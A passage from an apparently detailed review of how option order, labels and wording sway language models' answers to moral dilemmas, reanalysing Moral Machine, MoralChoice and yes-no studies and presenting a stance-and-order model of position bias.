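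Larger models split their choices more evenly between the two cases. LLaMa3.1-70B chose Case 1 46.0% of the time and Case 2 52.8%, and GPT-3.5's split was similarly even. These two models and GPT-4 showed more consistent preferences on several dimensions, although many of those preferences differed substantially from the ones in Takemoto's study.

The next test used four open models and 16 prompts. Eight prompts labeled the options "Case 1" and "Case 2". These were the original, the two swaps and five small rewordings, such as adding a separator between the instruction and the cases. The other eight were the same prompts with the labels "(A)" and "(B)". For the prompts with "Case" labels, the table below shows the share of choices that differed from those under the original prompt. Its last column covers all 16 prompts.

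| Model | Text swap | Label swap | Rewording that changed fewest choices | Same choice on all 16 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa2-7B | 51.7% | 65.0% | 14.5% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.2% | 10.0% | 6.2% | 0.01% |
| LLaMa3-8B | 43.1% | 38.8% | 28.2% | 1.3% |
| LLaMa3.1-70B | 19.3% | 36.7% | 10.9% | 12.6% |

The models ran at a temperature of 0.6, so some of these changes are random. The study has no baseline from repeating the same prompt, but the fourth column can serve as one, because rewording a prompt should change at least about as many choices as chance alone. Subtracting that column's rate from the text-swap rate leaves 8 percentage points for LLaMa3.1-70B and 72 for Mistral-7B. This difference is the average square of the pull, so the typical pull was at least roughly 0.3 in LLaMa3.1-70B and 0.85 in Mistral-7B. These figures combine the pulls of position and label.

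In the last column, a single changed choice across the 16 prompts counts as a failure. LLaMa3.1-70B still passed in 12.6% of scenarios, whereas a model choosing at random would pass in only about 0.003%. Something in the content of those scenarios clearly kept its choice steady.

### Did Mistral follow the label or the position?

Oh and Demberg's results suggest that Mistral-7B favored a position, though the two conclude that it preferred a specific label regardless of content. As the previous section showed, swapping the labels changes the chosen outcome if a model follows the label, but not if it follows position. The label swap changed only 10% of Mistral's choices, while moving the descriptions changed 78%.

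This reading depends on how the researchers counted flips. They define a flip as a change to "a different option", which could mean a different outcome or just a different printed label. Elsewhere, they write that a consistent model should give the opposite label after a swap, and that a flip rate of 0% means the model kept choosing the same scenario. Both remarks imply that they counted outcomes. Counting labels wouldn't support their conclusion either, because a model that always gave the same label would then have a flip rate of 0% under both swaps.

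Labels had some influence on Mistral's choices. Renaming the cases "(A)" and "(B)" while keeping their original order changed 38.3% of them. The study didn't include a line swap, which would have helped to measure the effects of label and position separately.

LLaMa2-7B may have been biased by both position and label. Suppose it favoured the second line and also the labels "Case 1" and "(B)". In the original prompt, Case 1 is on the first line, so the two biases would oppose each other, which would fit the model's almost even split. With the labels swapped, Case 1 is on the second line, so the biases would reinforce each other, which would fit the strong preference for "Case 1". They would also reinforce each other in an ordinary lettered list, where "(B)" comes second.

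### An easy question as a control

A model might change its answers because it can't follow the instructions rather than because the dilemma is hard. To check this, Oh and Demberg wrote scenarios with an obvious answer. In one case the car kills the pedestrians, and in the other it swerves and nobody dies. The correct answer was Case 1 in 50.11% of scenarios, so a model that always chose the same case would score about 50%.

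| Model | Average accuracy with "Case 1" and "Case 2" | Average accuracy with "(A)" and "(B)" | Correct on all 16 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa2-7B | 89.5% | 51.3% | 4.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 88.4% | 81.5% | 27.4% |
| LLaMa3-8B | 94.3% | 90.9% | 22.9% |
| LLaMa3.1-70B | 99.4% | 94.1% | 64.5% |

With the original labels, all four models usually avoided killing anyone. When the options were labelled with letters, LLaMa2-7B did little better than chance because it kept answering "(B)". Its accuracy was 53.0% with the letters in their usual order but 92.7% when "(B)" came first. Oh and Demberg suggest that this unusual format made the model attend to the content. Its biases towards "(B)" and towards the second line may instead have cancelled each other out.

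The same format had the opposite effect on other models. LLaMa3-8B's accuracy fell from 96.9% to 48.3% and LLaMa3.1-70B's from 97.7% to 79.2%. The researchers think the models had rarely or never seen a list that starts with B. If so, the unfamiliar format also helped cause some of the flips when the labels were swapped in the dilemmas, and the text swap better shows how these models handle ordinary lists.

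### Do the flips show a lack of moral reasoning?

From these results, Oh and Demberg conclude that the models "lack the capability for moral reasoning in dilemma situations". They argue that the larger models understood the task, as the control shows, so their inconsistency in the dilemmas must come from a failure to represent moral values or to weigh them against each other.

In most scenarios, Mistral-7B spared whichever group was described first, switching its choice when the descriptions were swapped. The facts about the two groups therefore didn't determine its choice in those scenarios, and a user who relied on a single answer would mostly be seeing the effect of order.

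But a model can also change its answer because its preference between the groups is weak. Oh and Demberg tested this indirectly by selecting about 1,000 scenarios per dimension in which the groups differed in only one respect. They compared three prompts at a time: the original, a changed version, and the same changed version with letters. The table shows how often LLaMa3.1-70B's three choices were not all the same when the change was a text swap.

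| The groups differ only in | Choices not all the same |
|---|---|
| Species | 4.3% |
| Number | 16.2% |
| Social status | 38.7% |
| Age | 72.5% |
| Gender | 76.4% |
| Fitness | 78.2% |

The model was very consistent about sparing humans over pets and fairly consistent about saving more lives. When the groups differed only in age, gender or fitness, its choices were about as unstable as coin tosses. Many people would say that a pedestrian's gender or fitness shouldn't matter, and Takemoto notes that Germany's ethics commission on automated driving calls for equal treatment regardless of such traits. A model that agreed would have no reason to prefer either group, but the prompt required it to choose one, so the overall pattern doesn't look like an inability to weigh moral considerations.

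Oh and Demberg treat a flip rate of about 50% as a sign of guessing, which makes the models look less consistent than they were. That rate is correct for two prompts, but with three prompts, random answers fail to match 75% of the time. LLaMa3-8B averaged between 45% and 67% on the six dimensions. Oh and Demberg describe this as similar to 50% and conclude that the model couldn't distinguish the groups, but its answers were more consistent than guessing would produce on all six. This still doesn't show that it had moral preferences, because a model that always picks the option in the same position also looks stable when only the punctuation changes. When the option text was swapped, its flip rates were between 64% and 81%, close to the 75% expected from guessing.

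The control also does not rule out other explanations. LLaMa3.1-70B answered all 16 prompts correctly in only 64.5% of the easy scenarios. Formatting alone therefore caused at least one error in more than a third of the scenarios that required no moral weighing, and it presumably affected answers to the dilemmas as well.

Finally, the prompt told the models to reply with one word, so they couldn't write out any reasoning before choosing. Oh and Demberg acknowledge that a one-word answer gives no information about the reasons behind it. Their experiments show that these models' one-word choices were unreliable, but don't show that the models can't reason about morality.

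Oh and Demberg's criticism of the earlier method is better supported. They write in their abstract that previous conclusions about the moral judgements of language models "cannot be upheld". The Royal Society's news release, carried in Scimex's *Chatbots make inconsistent moral judgements*, uses the milder phrase "may be flawed". The stronger wording is fair for Takemoto's numerical effects, since the scenarios were unbalanced on eight of the nine dimensions. But the broad preferences for saving humans and saving more lives persisted in the largest open model that Oh and Demberg retested.

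### Later Moral Machine studies

The first follow-up to Takemoto's study, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024), extended the comparison to 52 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. It used the same kind of scenarios and prompts. The article doesn't mention balancing the order of the cases or list order as a limitation. It first appeared in November 2024, five months before the criticism was published.

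The next study, *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026), came out in January 2026, when the criticism was already public. It tested 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and 1,000 billion parameters and measured how far each model's profile of nine effects was from the human profile. A tenfold increase in model size reduced this distance by about 21%. Models that reasoned at length before answering also came closer to the human profile, especially if they were small.

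The article cites Oh and Demberg once, in its limitations. Takemoto writes that different prompts might change the size of the relationship, but "we expect directional trends to remain consistent". The article doesn't mention the uneven attributes or report how often each attribute fell in Case 1, and it refers readers to the original study for how the scenarios were generated. The program may have been corrected since 2023, but nothing in the article indicates that it was.

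This matters for the main finding because a decline in order effects could produce the same trend. In Oh and Demberg's tests, a small model such as OLMo gave the same answer almost every time, while LLaMa3.1-70B divided its answers almost evenly. With balanced scenarios, a model that always gives the same answer scores zero on every dimension, which puts it at some distance from the human profile. With the original lopsided scenarios, it gets large false preferences, several of them opposite to people's. In both cases, a model would move closer to the human profile if its answers merely depended less on position or label, revealing preferences it already had.

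The same explanation could apply to the benefit of reasoning, but it hasn't been tested, and larger models may well have learned human preferences better too. Takemoto could separate the two explanations by running each scenario in both orders and reporting, for each of the 75 configurations, how strongly option order affects its choices and how far it is from the human profile.

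## How large are the effects, and which models show them?

Some recent models show no measurable order effect on moral questions, while in others the order of the options changes about a third of the replies. The same model can show either result, depending on how the options are labelled. A ranking of models by order sensitivity is therefore valid only for the question format used to produce it.

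Most of the recent figures come from two studies. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, estimated position and label effects in ten models with the crossed design described earlier. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, gave four OpenAI models two famous dilemmas and changed "Yes or No" to "No or Yes" in the instruction. The table also includes three studies from the previous sections.

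| Study | Models | Dilemmas | What changed | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 12 models, now obsolete | 1,367 MoralChoice scenarios | Texts, labels or whole lines | Consistency score | Average of 60.7% in high-ambiguity scenarios and 84.8% in low-ambiguity ones |
| Oh and Demberg | 4 open models, now old | Moral Machine scenarios | Option texts | Flip rate | 19.3% (LLaMa3.1-70B) to 78.2% (Mistral-7B) |
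| Won and colleagues | 9 models | 18 dilemmas in Korean | Order of the options | Dilemmas locked to one letter | 11 of 18 for Claude Opus 4.8, where chance would give about 6 |
| Himmelreich | 4 OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 | Trolley and footbridge | Order of "yes" and "no" | Share of "yes" answers | From 12 points lower to 8 points higher when "yes" comes last |
| Huang | 10 models in use in mid-2026 | 18 dilemmas | Order of "yes" and "no" | Position pull | −0.33 to +0.05 |

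### The measures are not interchangeable

Imagine a model that chooses an outcome 20 percentage points less often when it comes first than when it comes second. On one dilemma the model has no overall preference, and it picks the outcome 40% of the time in first place and 60% in second. On another it has a clear preference, and the figures are 70% and 90%. The measures in the table above would describe the two dilemmas like this:

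| Measure | No preference (40% and 60%) | Clear preference (70% and 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Position pull | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Flip rate at temperature 1 | 52% | 34% |
| Flip rate at temperature 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Chance of looking locked, with 20 answers in each order | 59% | 2% |

Option order shifts the model's preference equally in both dilemmas, but at temperature 0, swapping the order always changes its choice in the first dilemma and never in the second. At temperature 1, most of the changes are random, since asking twice with the same order would already produce different choices 48% of the time in the first dilemma and 30% in the second.

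Mistral-7B's flip rate of 78.2% therefore can't be compared directly with a position pull of −0.33. The rough conversion in the previous section put Mistral's typical pull at 0.85 or more. That is far larger than any pull Huang found in newer models, but it combines the effects of position and label.

Averaging over dilemmas causes another difference, because opposite pulls cancel in an average but not in a flip rate.

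### Older models on the MoralChoice scenarios

Zhou and colleagues tested twelve models, from small open ones such as Gemma-2B and Phi-2 to Llama-3-70B, GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. They took the most probable label from the open models and ran the commercial ones at temperature 0, so randomness should explain few of the changes in the models' answers.

The average scores of 60.7% for high-ambiguity scenarios and 84.8% for low-ambiguity scenarios look better than they are, because a model that always gives the same letter, or always picks the option listed first, still passes one of the three swaps and so averages 33%. A model would score about 60.7% if it chose by content in 41% of the high-ambiguity scenarios and by a fixed letter or position in the rest. The equivalent share for the low-ambiguity scenarios is about 77%.

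Zhou and colleagues also tried to calculate how consistent each model would be without its biases, but their correction seems to adjust the score in the wrong direction. They explain that position and label bias both lower the score under the text swap, so removing them should raise it. As printed, their formula lowers that score when either bias is large.

The effects varied widely between models. They were most extreme in Llama-2-13b, whose answer was fixed at "B" and whose scores on two of the swaps were almost 80 points apart in high-ambiguity scenarios. Mistral-7B's scores barely depended on the type of swap in low-ambiguity scenarios but varied considerably in high-ambiguity ones. Larger models were not reliably more consistent. Llama-2-7b was more consistent than Llama-2-70b in both sets of scenarios, although Meta trained the two on the same data.

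Zhou and colleagues looked most closely at GPT-3.5-turbo, testing it with different labels and with none. Without labels, the model answered by repeating the action it chose. Some prompts also included solved examples.

| Format | Average consistency, high ambiguity | Average consistency, low ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 53.9% | 78.3% |
| C and D | 68.8% | 43.0% |
| No labels | 71.6% | 96.9% |
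| A and B, with solved examples | 78.9% | 97.7% |
| No labels, with solved examples | 86.5% | 99.4% |

Changing the option letters to C and D made GPT-3.5-turbo more consistent in the hard scenarios but much less consistent in the easy ones, where it was less consistent than random choice would be. Zhou and colleagues had not expected this. Researchers who tested only one pair of letters would have missed it, and their conclusion about which scenarios the model handled better would have depended on the pair they used.

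The version without labels measures position more cleanly because option letters can't affect the choice. GPT-3.5-turbo still changed its choice in 28.4% of the high-ambiguity scenarios. Adding solved examples cut that to 13.5%, so much of the effect depended on the prompt.

### Position pulls in recent models

In Huang's yes-no questions, the bias is towards an answer word rather than an action. An unbiased model would say "yes" half the time overall, whatever its moral view.

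Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning had the largest pull in the yes-no questions, at −0.33 (95% interval −0.42 to −0.25). Huang's estimates imply that it said "yes" 13% of the time when the instruction read "yes or no" and 46% of the time when the instruction read "no or yes". A researcher would have found a strong bias towards "no" using only the first instruction, but hardly any using only the second. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose pull was −0.21, the corresponding shares were 5% and 26%, so it favoured "no" in both orders, but more strongly with "yes or no".

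The next table covers all ten models. The first column of figures comes from questions answered with "yes" or "no", and the next two come from questions where letters stand for the verdicts. Negative numbers mean a pull towards the last answer or the letter B. The final column adds the two letter estimates to give the total pull that a text swap would show in an ordinary list where A always comes first. The Claude and GPT models answered without reasoning, and the two Gemini models used a high reasoning setting, the only one Huang tested for them.

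| Model | Position, "yes" and "no" | Position, A and B | Label, A over B | Total in an ordinary A-B list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.33 (−0.42 to −0.25) | −0.15 (−0.25 to −0.07) | −0.05 (−0.10 to 0.00) | −0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.21 (−0.27 to −0.15) | −0.08 (−0.15 to −0.01) | −0.40 (−0.62 to −0.18) | −0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.13 (−0.23 to −0.05) | 0.01 (−0.05 to 0.08) | −0.10 (−0.20 to −0.01) | −0.09 |
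| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.04 (−0.09 to 0.00) | −0.22 (−0.35 to −0.10) | −0.07 (−0.14 to −0.01) | −0.29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.09 (−0.14 to −0.05) | 0.09 (0.03 to 0.14) | −0.32 (−0.46 to −0.20) | −0.24 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.01 (−0.03 to 0.04) | 0.07 (−0.04 to 0.18) | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.01) | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 (−0.05 to 0.01) | −0.04 (−0.08 to 0.00) | 0.06 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.05 (−0.09 to −0.01) | −0.07 (−0.12 to −0.02) | −0.12 (−0.16 to −0.07) | −0.19 |
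| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.05 (0.02 to 0.08) | −0.06 (−0.12 to −0.01) | −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.03) | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.03 (0.00 to 0.07) | −0.02 (−0.05 to 0.00) | −0.02 (−0.04 to 0.01) | −0.04 |

In the yes-no questions, every sizable position effect in a Claude model favors the last answer, while both Gemini models favor the first. The Gemini effects are small, and the interval for Gemini 3 Flash starts at 0.002, which is close enough to zero to discount the effect. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini show no detectable effect, and GPT-5.6 Luna slightly favors the last answer.

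The final column is the most relevant to studies that use lettered options. Nine of its ten totals are negative, so the verdict labeled "B" and listed second has an advantage, although several totals are too small to matter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is 47 percentage points less likely to choose a verdict when it is labeled "A" and listed first than when it is labeled "B" and listed second. But these prompts ask for a verdict on one action, so the totals may differ when a prompt lists two actions.

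### Labels can remove or reverse a position effect

Claude Sonnet 5 is the least affected of the Claude models on yes-no questions, but its position pull varies with the answer labels. The pull is −0.04 with the words "yes" and "no", −0.22 with letters, and −0.23 with the numbers 1 and 2 (interval −0.33 to −0.13). With plus and minus signs, it is near zero (0.02, interval −0.07 to 0.10).

In other models, the direction of the effect changes with the answer format. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leans towards the last answer in yes-no questions, at −0.13, and towards the first with plus and minus signs, at 0.13 (interval 0.01 to 0.25). With the Chinese words for yes and no, the lean towards the first answer is 0.21. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite leans slightly towards the first answer with words and slightly towards the last with letters. Huang concludes that the direction of an order effect depends on the question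 format and is not a trait of a company's models.

Claude Opus 5 responds more to an option's letter than to its position. It favours B over A by 32 percentage points, but has only a small preference for the first answer. When the options are labelled 1 and 2, both effects are close to zero. The preference for B suggests that Claude Opus 4.8, which always answered "B" on one of Won and colleagues' dilemmas, was responding to the letter rather than to the option's position. This is only a hint, because the two studies used different languages and question formats.

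Labels that are themselves answers can have larger effects. GPT-5.5 has no measurable preference between 1 and 2 as labels for the verdicts, but it favours "I do not" over "I do" by 27 points. GPT-5.4 mini favours "I do not" by 55 points, while GPT-5.6 Luna instead favours "I do" by 29 points. A researcher who replaces letters with short phrases to avoid a bias towards "B" could therefore introduce a larger bias.

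### How secure the recent estimates are

Huang wrote or collected ten more dilemmas and tested Claude Haiku 4.5 again. The model's position effect in yes-no questions was −0.32 (interval −0.37 to −0.27), almost the same as on the original dilemmas.

Replacing "approve" and "oppose" with full questions cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's pull by about half, to −0.11, even though the stories and the printed order of the answers were the same. Claude Haiku 4.5's pull was −0.36, not detectably different from the original.

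Another weakness of the Claude Sonnet 4.5 figures is that only 736 of the 1,728 planned sets of yes-no prompts were complete, because the program couldn't read many of the answers. On questions with "oppose", it could read 98.5% of the answers when "yes" came first but only 56.1% when "no" came first, so the complete sets may not be typical of all the questions. With letters, the complete sets came from only 11 dilemmas, which makes the label effect of −0.40 the least reliable of the large effects in the table.

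Some of the smaller effects may be due to chance, since Huang estimated so many. The main results include 276 estimates of position, label and other response biases, and 139 of their intervals exclude zero. If no model had any bias, about 14 would still exclude zero by chance. After a correction for multiple comparisons, and with effects below 0.05 ignored, 20 of the 23 configurations still showed at least one of these biases. The exceptions were the two Gemini models and GPT-5.5 at its high reasoning setting.

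### "No or Yes" in OpenAI's older models

Himmelreich checked a 2025 claim by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl that an OpenAI reasoning model was more utilitarian than GPT-4o, meaning that it more often endorsed sacrificing one person to save five. The three researchers had asked the models, "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and requested a yes or no and the number of deaths. In the footbridge version, they asked in the same way about pushing a person off a bridge.

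Himmelreich tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which don't reason before answering, and o3-mini and o3, which do. All four models date from July 2024 to April 2025. The table shows how 100 answers to each prompt changed when "Yes or No" became "No or Yes".

| Model | Trolley: yes | Footbridge: yes | Footbridge: no | Footbridge: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 → 14 | 0 → 0 | 97 → 100 | 2 → 0 |
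| GPT-4o-mini | 100 → 88 | 7 → 0 | 93 → 100 | 0 → 0 |
| o3-mini | 100 → 100 | 2 → 2 | 12 → 46 | 86 → 52 |
| o3 | 86 → 94 | 5 → 6 | 40 → 66 | 55 → 28 |

GPT-4o-mini is the clearest case of a position effect. In both dilemmas it answered "yes" less often when "yes" came last, by 12 and 7 points. But the effect depended on the rest of the prompt. When Himmelreich described the trolley scenario instead of naming it, the model answered "yes" 100 times out of 100 in both orders.

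Even the original 100% is doubtful as a measure of the model's view. Himmelreich also asked whether one should *not* pull the lever, and offered "Yes, don't pull the lever" before "No, pull the lever". GPT-4o-mini chose "yes" 91% of the time, which contradicts its earlier answers. It may have been favoring the word "yes" or the first option, since "yes" came first in both versions. Neither tendency explains its answers in the footbridge case, where it nearly always chose "no".

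For o3-mini and o3, the order mostly affected whether they answered the footbridge question at all. With "No or Yes", many of their refusals became "no" answers, and the number of "yes" answers barely changed. o3-mini answered "yes" twice in each order, but its clear answers rose from 14 to 48, so the share of "yes" among them fell from 14% to 4%. In a study that excluded refusals, the model would have seemed to shift from "yes" to "no" on pushing the person.

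GPT-4o's unchanged 14% on the trolley case isn't evidence of a stable view either, because about 70 of its 100 replies in each order gave no clear answer. It either refused or discussed the dilemma without deciding. When the prompt was reworded to describe the scenario, GPT-4o said "yes" every time in both orders. Himmelreich suggests that the original wording, which asks for personal advice, had triggered its safety training.

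### Results also change with the date

GPT-4o's answers to the trolley question changed more between dates than between orders. On 5 March 2026, 30.3% of its 1,000 replies to the original prompt were "yes", and the rate stayed between 30.0% and 30.4% in each quarter of the run. Nine days later, Himmelreich sent the same prompt to the same version of the model, and 14% of the replies were "yes". Himmelreich thinks OpenAI may have changed its safety filters or other software around the model.

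If Himmelreich had tested "Yes or No" on the first date and "No or Yes" on the second, the result would have looked like a 16-point order effect. Running both orders in the same session, ideally alternating them, avoids this mistake.

Order effects can change over time. Huang compared answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August 2026, with reasoning off and the same model name. A measure of the model's pull towards the last answer fell by about half in seven weeks, from −0.18 to −0.09, while its overall bias in ordinary "yes or no" questions stayed at −0.27. The comparison used only 11 matched groups of questions, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

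Models also differ in how often they change their answers when the prompt stays the same. When Huang repeated identical prompts days or weeks later, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a different answer 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 14.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna. If reordering the options changed 15% of answers, that would therefore be strong evidence of an order effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5 but almost no evidence of one in GPT-5.6 Luna.

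### Are newer or larger models less affected?

On yes-no questions, the three Claude Sonnet models seem to improve with each release, with position pulls of −0.21, −0.13 and −0.04. When the test uses letters instead, the pulls are −0.08, 0.01 and −0.22, and the newest model does worst. Both series come from Huang and cover the same dilemmas, so the difference in format is enough to reverse the trend.

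Position effects also vary among OpenAI's small models. GPT-4o-mini leaned towards the first answer in Himmelreich's trolley question. The later gpt-5-mini favoured the last-listed option in the yes-no questions of *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, and GPT-5.4 mini showed no position effect in Huang's study. The three studies asked different questions, so these results can't establish a trend, but they give no reason to assume that a small model will behave like its predecessor.

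Model size doesn't reliably predict how large the effects are. Oh and Demberg found that larger open models divided their choices more evenly between positions, but Zhou and colleagues found little relation between size and consistency. In Huang's tests without reasoning, GPT-5.4 mini had smaller combined effects in a lettered list than Claude Opus 5, a much more capable model.

Studies disagree partly because they use different dilemmas. GPT-4o rejected pushing the person off the footbridge at least 97 times in 100 in either order, which leaves almost no room for an order effect. If a test consists mostly of such cases, a model will look robust even if order strongly affects its answers to harder questions. The gap between the high- and low-ambiguity scenarios in Zhou and colleagues' results is consistent with this.

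Huang collected the answers between June and August 2026, so the estimates don't cover any model released since then. Given the drift in Claude Sonnet 4.6, they may also no longer be exact for the models they do cover.

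## Are order effects only tie-breaking when a model has no clear preference?

Order effects are largest on dilemmas where a model has no clear preference, but they aren't limited to exact ties. In some models, option position can override a moderate preference. Other models that are about as undecided show no position effect.

On the tie-breaking view, order affects a model's choice only when the model has no preference between the options. A model that rates two actions equally still has to name one in a forced choice, so it may follow a rule such as taking the first option or always answering "A". Similarly, a shopper facing two identical tins of soup may take the nearer one without preferring soup from the front of the shelf. On this view, a changed choice does no harm because the model rates both answers equally. The model's real preferences also stay intact, since the rule applies only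 when it has none. If the view is right, order should stop mattering as soon as the model rates one option slightly better.

### The case from *Utility Engineering*

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for this view in *Utility Engineering*. They gave 23 models, all now old, pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The researchers usually sent each prompt ten times at temperature 1, used both orders and pooled the answers. From these they estimated a utility for each description, a number that is higher the more the model favours it. If a model's pooled answers split evenly between two descriptions, their utilities are about equal.

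Critics soon pointed out that for several pairs, the order of the options affected the answer more than their content did. They took this as a sign that the preferences were weak, or that the experiment was measuring a habit of answering. Mazeika and colleagues replied in an appendix that "always pick A" is a strategy models have learned for expressing indifference.

Their main example is GPT-4o's choice between a car and a sum of money. In both orders, the model chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000, but at $3,000 it answered "A" both times. In a small sample of pairs without a clear winner, GPT-4o often favoured "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". The appendix also reports that across many models, utilities estimated from both orders predicted new choices much better than those estimated from only one.

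In the car example, GPT-4o responded to the amounts and defaulted to a letter only at the middle one. This doesn't show that it was exactly indifferent there. Someone who is indifferent between a car and $3,000 should take the money at $3,100. If GPT-4o still answered "A" in both orders at $2,900 and $3,100, it could be indifferent throughout that range only if it didn't care about $100. It might instead have slight preferences that are outweighed by its bias toward the letter. Or it might have no settled ranking of cars against money in that range, which Mazeika and colleagues elsewhere call a preferential gap. Their example uses only three amounts, so it can't distinguish these possibilities, and pooling the orders records all of them as an even split.

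The improved predictions don't settle the question either, because pooling both orders should improve them whether the model is indifferent or biased. Suppose a model mildly prefers the car, but a stronger bias towards answering "A" hides this preference. With one order, the data contain a confident choice that depends on which option the researchers listed first. Pooling both orders replaces it with 50–50, which is closer to a mild preference than a confident choice of the wrong option is.

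*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) challenges another of the paper's results, that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o consistently rated lives from different countries as equal. On a four-point scale without the midpoint, it produced a hierarchy of countries. This supports the idea that forced choices hide indifference, but undermines the claim that indifference shows up as an even split when a choice is forced. GPT-4o may instead have weak preferences but choose the neutral answer when it can, so choosing the midpoint doesn't prove that it is indifferent.

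### Clear and ambiguous scenarios

If order effects only break ties, they should be rare when one action is obviously better. Zhou and colleagues' results fit this prediction, with average consistency of 84.8% in low-ambiguity scenarios and 60.7% in high-ambiguity ones. On the text swap, all twelve models were more consistent in the low-ambiguity scenarios. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Same choice after text swap, low ambiguity | Same choice after text swap, high ambiguity |
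|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 99.9% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.4% | 85.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 98.1% | 61.2% |
| Llama-2-70b | 88.2% | 20.9% |
| Llama-3-8b | 86.0% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2b | 52.4% | 31.9% |

Mistral-7B fits the tie-breaking view well, since it was almost perfectly consistent when one action was better. Gemma-2b doesn't fit it, because reversing the order changed its choice in 47.6% of the low-ambiguity scenarios, which means it chose the clearly worse action in one of the two orders. Its choices almost never changed when only the letters were swapped, which suggests that position was the cause. Gemma-7b had the opposite problem, keeping its choice in only 28.8% of the low-ambiguity scenarios when the letters were swapped. These are small, obsolete models, and they may have had trouble with the format, as some models did in Oh and Demberg's control with an obvious answer. But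 the lack of a clear preference can't be explained by a tie between the actions when the choice is whether to slow down for a pedestrian or accelerate.

Zhou and colleagues also recorded how much probability the ten open models gave to the letter they chose. Models were generally more confident in the low-ambiguity scenarios, as the tie-breaking view predicts. But in both sets of scenarios, average confidence explained less than 1% of the differences in consistency between models. Phi-2 had low confidence but was consistent, while Gemma-2b was confident in both sets but inconsistent. Ten models provide only weak evidence, but the result is unsurprising, since a model that always answers "B" would have high confidence in that letter whichever option it labels.

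### Huang's model of stance and order

A model may have a clear preference in a scenario that divides people, so comparing the two sets is only an indirect test. A better test needs a measure of the model's own view that doesn't come from a forced choice. Huang asked each model to rate how acceptable each of the two actions was, in separate conversations. The 24 versions of the rating task varied the scale, its direction and the wording. Huang converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, then subtracted one action's average from the other's. The resulting stance, θ, runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when the model rates both actions equally.

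When Huang compared these stances with the yes-no answers, the bias disappeared on dilemmas where a model was decided. Near the tie, the two versions of a question produced very different answers, and the difference consistently went in one direction. A short formula describes this pattern:

p = σ((θ ± m)/s)

- p is the probability that the model chooses an outcome. The plus sign applies when that outcome has the first position and the minus sign when it has the last. In Huang's yes-no questions, this is the position of the answer word that supports the outcome.
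- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% at zero and approaches 100% for large positive numbers.
- θ is the stance from the ratings.
- m is the model's susceptibility to order. Putting an outcome first has the same effect as raising θ by m. A negative m means that the model favours the last position.
- s is called decisiveness, although a smaller value means a more decisive model. It sets how gradually the answer changes as θ moves away from zero.

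Every model ran at temperature 1, but the fitted values of s ranged from 0.03 to 0.95, so decisiveness in this sense is not the same as sampling temperature.

In a hypothetical example, a model has m = 0.2 and s = 0.2. When two outcomes are tied, the formula gives the model a σ(1) = 73% chance of choosing an outcome if it is listed first and a σ(−1) = 27% chance if it is listed last.

| Stance θ | Outcome first | Outcome last | Position pull |
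|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 82% | 38% | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 88% | 50% | 0.38 |
| 0.4 | 95% | 73% | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 99.3% | 95.3% | 0.04 |

The model is equally susceptible to order in every row, but the effect is barely visible at θ = 0.8 because both probabilities are close to 100%. At θ = 0.1 the model has a preference, but order still reverses its most likely answer, as it does whenever the preference is smaller than m.

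The smaller m is, the closer order effects come to pure tie-breaking. With m and s both at 0.02, the probabilities at a tie are again 73% and 27%. But at θ = 0.1 they are 99.8% and 98.2%, so even a mild preference outweighs the effect of position.

For Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning, Huang estimated m at −0.35 (95% interval −0.53 to −0.24) and s at 0.39. This m corresponds to 3.5 points on a rating scale from 0 to 10. Suppose the model rated one action at 7 and the alternative at 3.5, a gap that is hard to call a tie. The formula would give the better-rated action a probability of about 50% in first position and 86% in last.

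The formula is an approximation that assumes m is the same for every dilemma and the ratings are a sound measure of the model's view. Huang used Claude Haiku 4.5's fit to predict its average pull on the ten extra dilemmas. The prediction of −0.37 was further from the observed −0.32 than the original average was. For individual dilemmas, the predictions were only weakly correlated with the results (0.39). The evidence supports the general pattern of large effects near ties and small ones elsewhere better than it supports any exact figure for m.

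### Three meanings of a near-zero average

If every dilemma in a test had a stance of 0.8, the invented model above would show an average pull of 0.04 and appear almost unaffected by order. A near-zero average can therefore mean that order doesn't affect the model, or that the model's preferences on the test's dilemmas were too strong for the effect to show. In other cases, the data aren't sufficient to distinguish between these explanations. Huang gives an example of each of these three cases.

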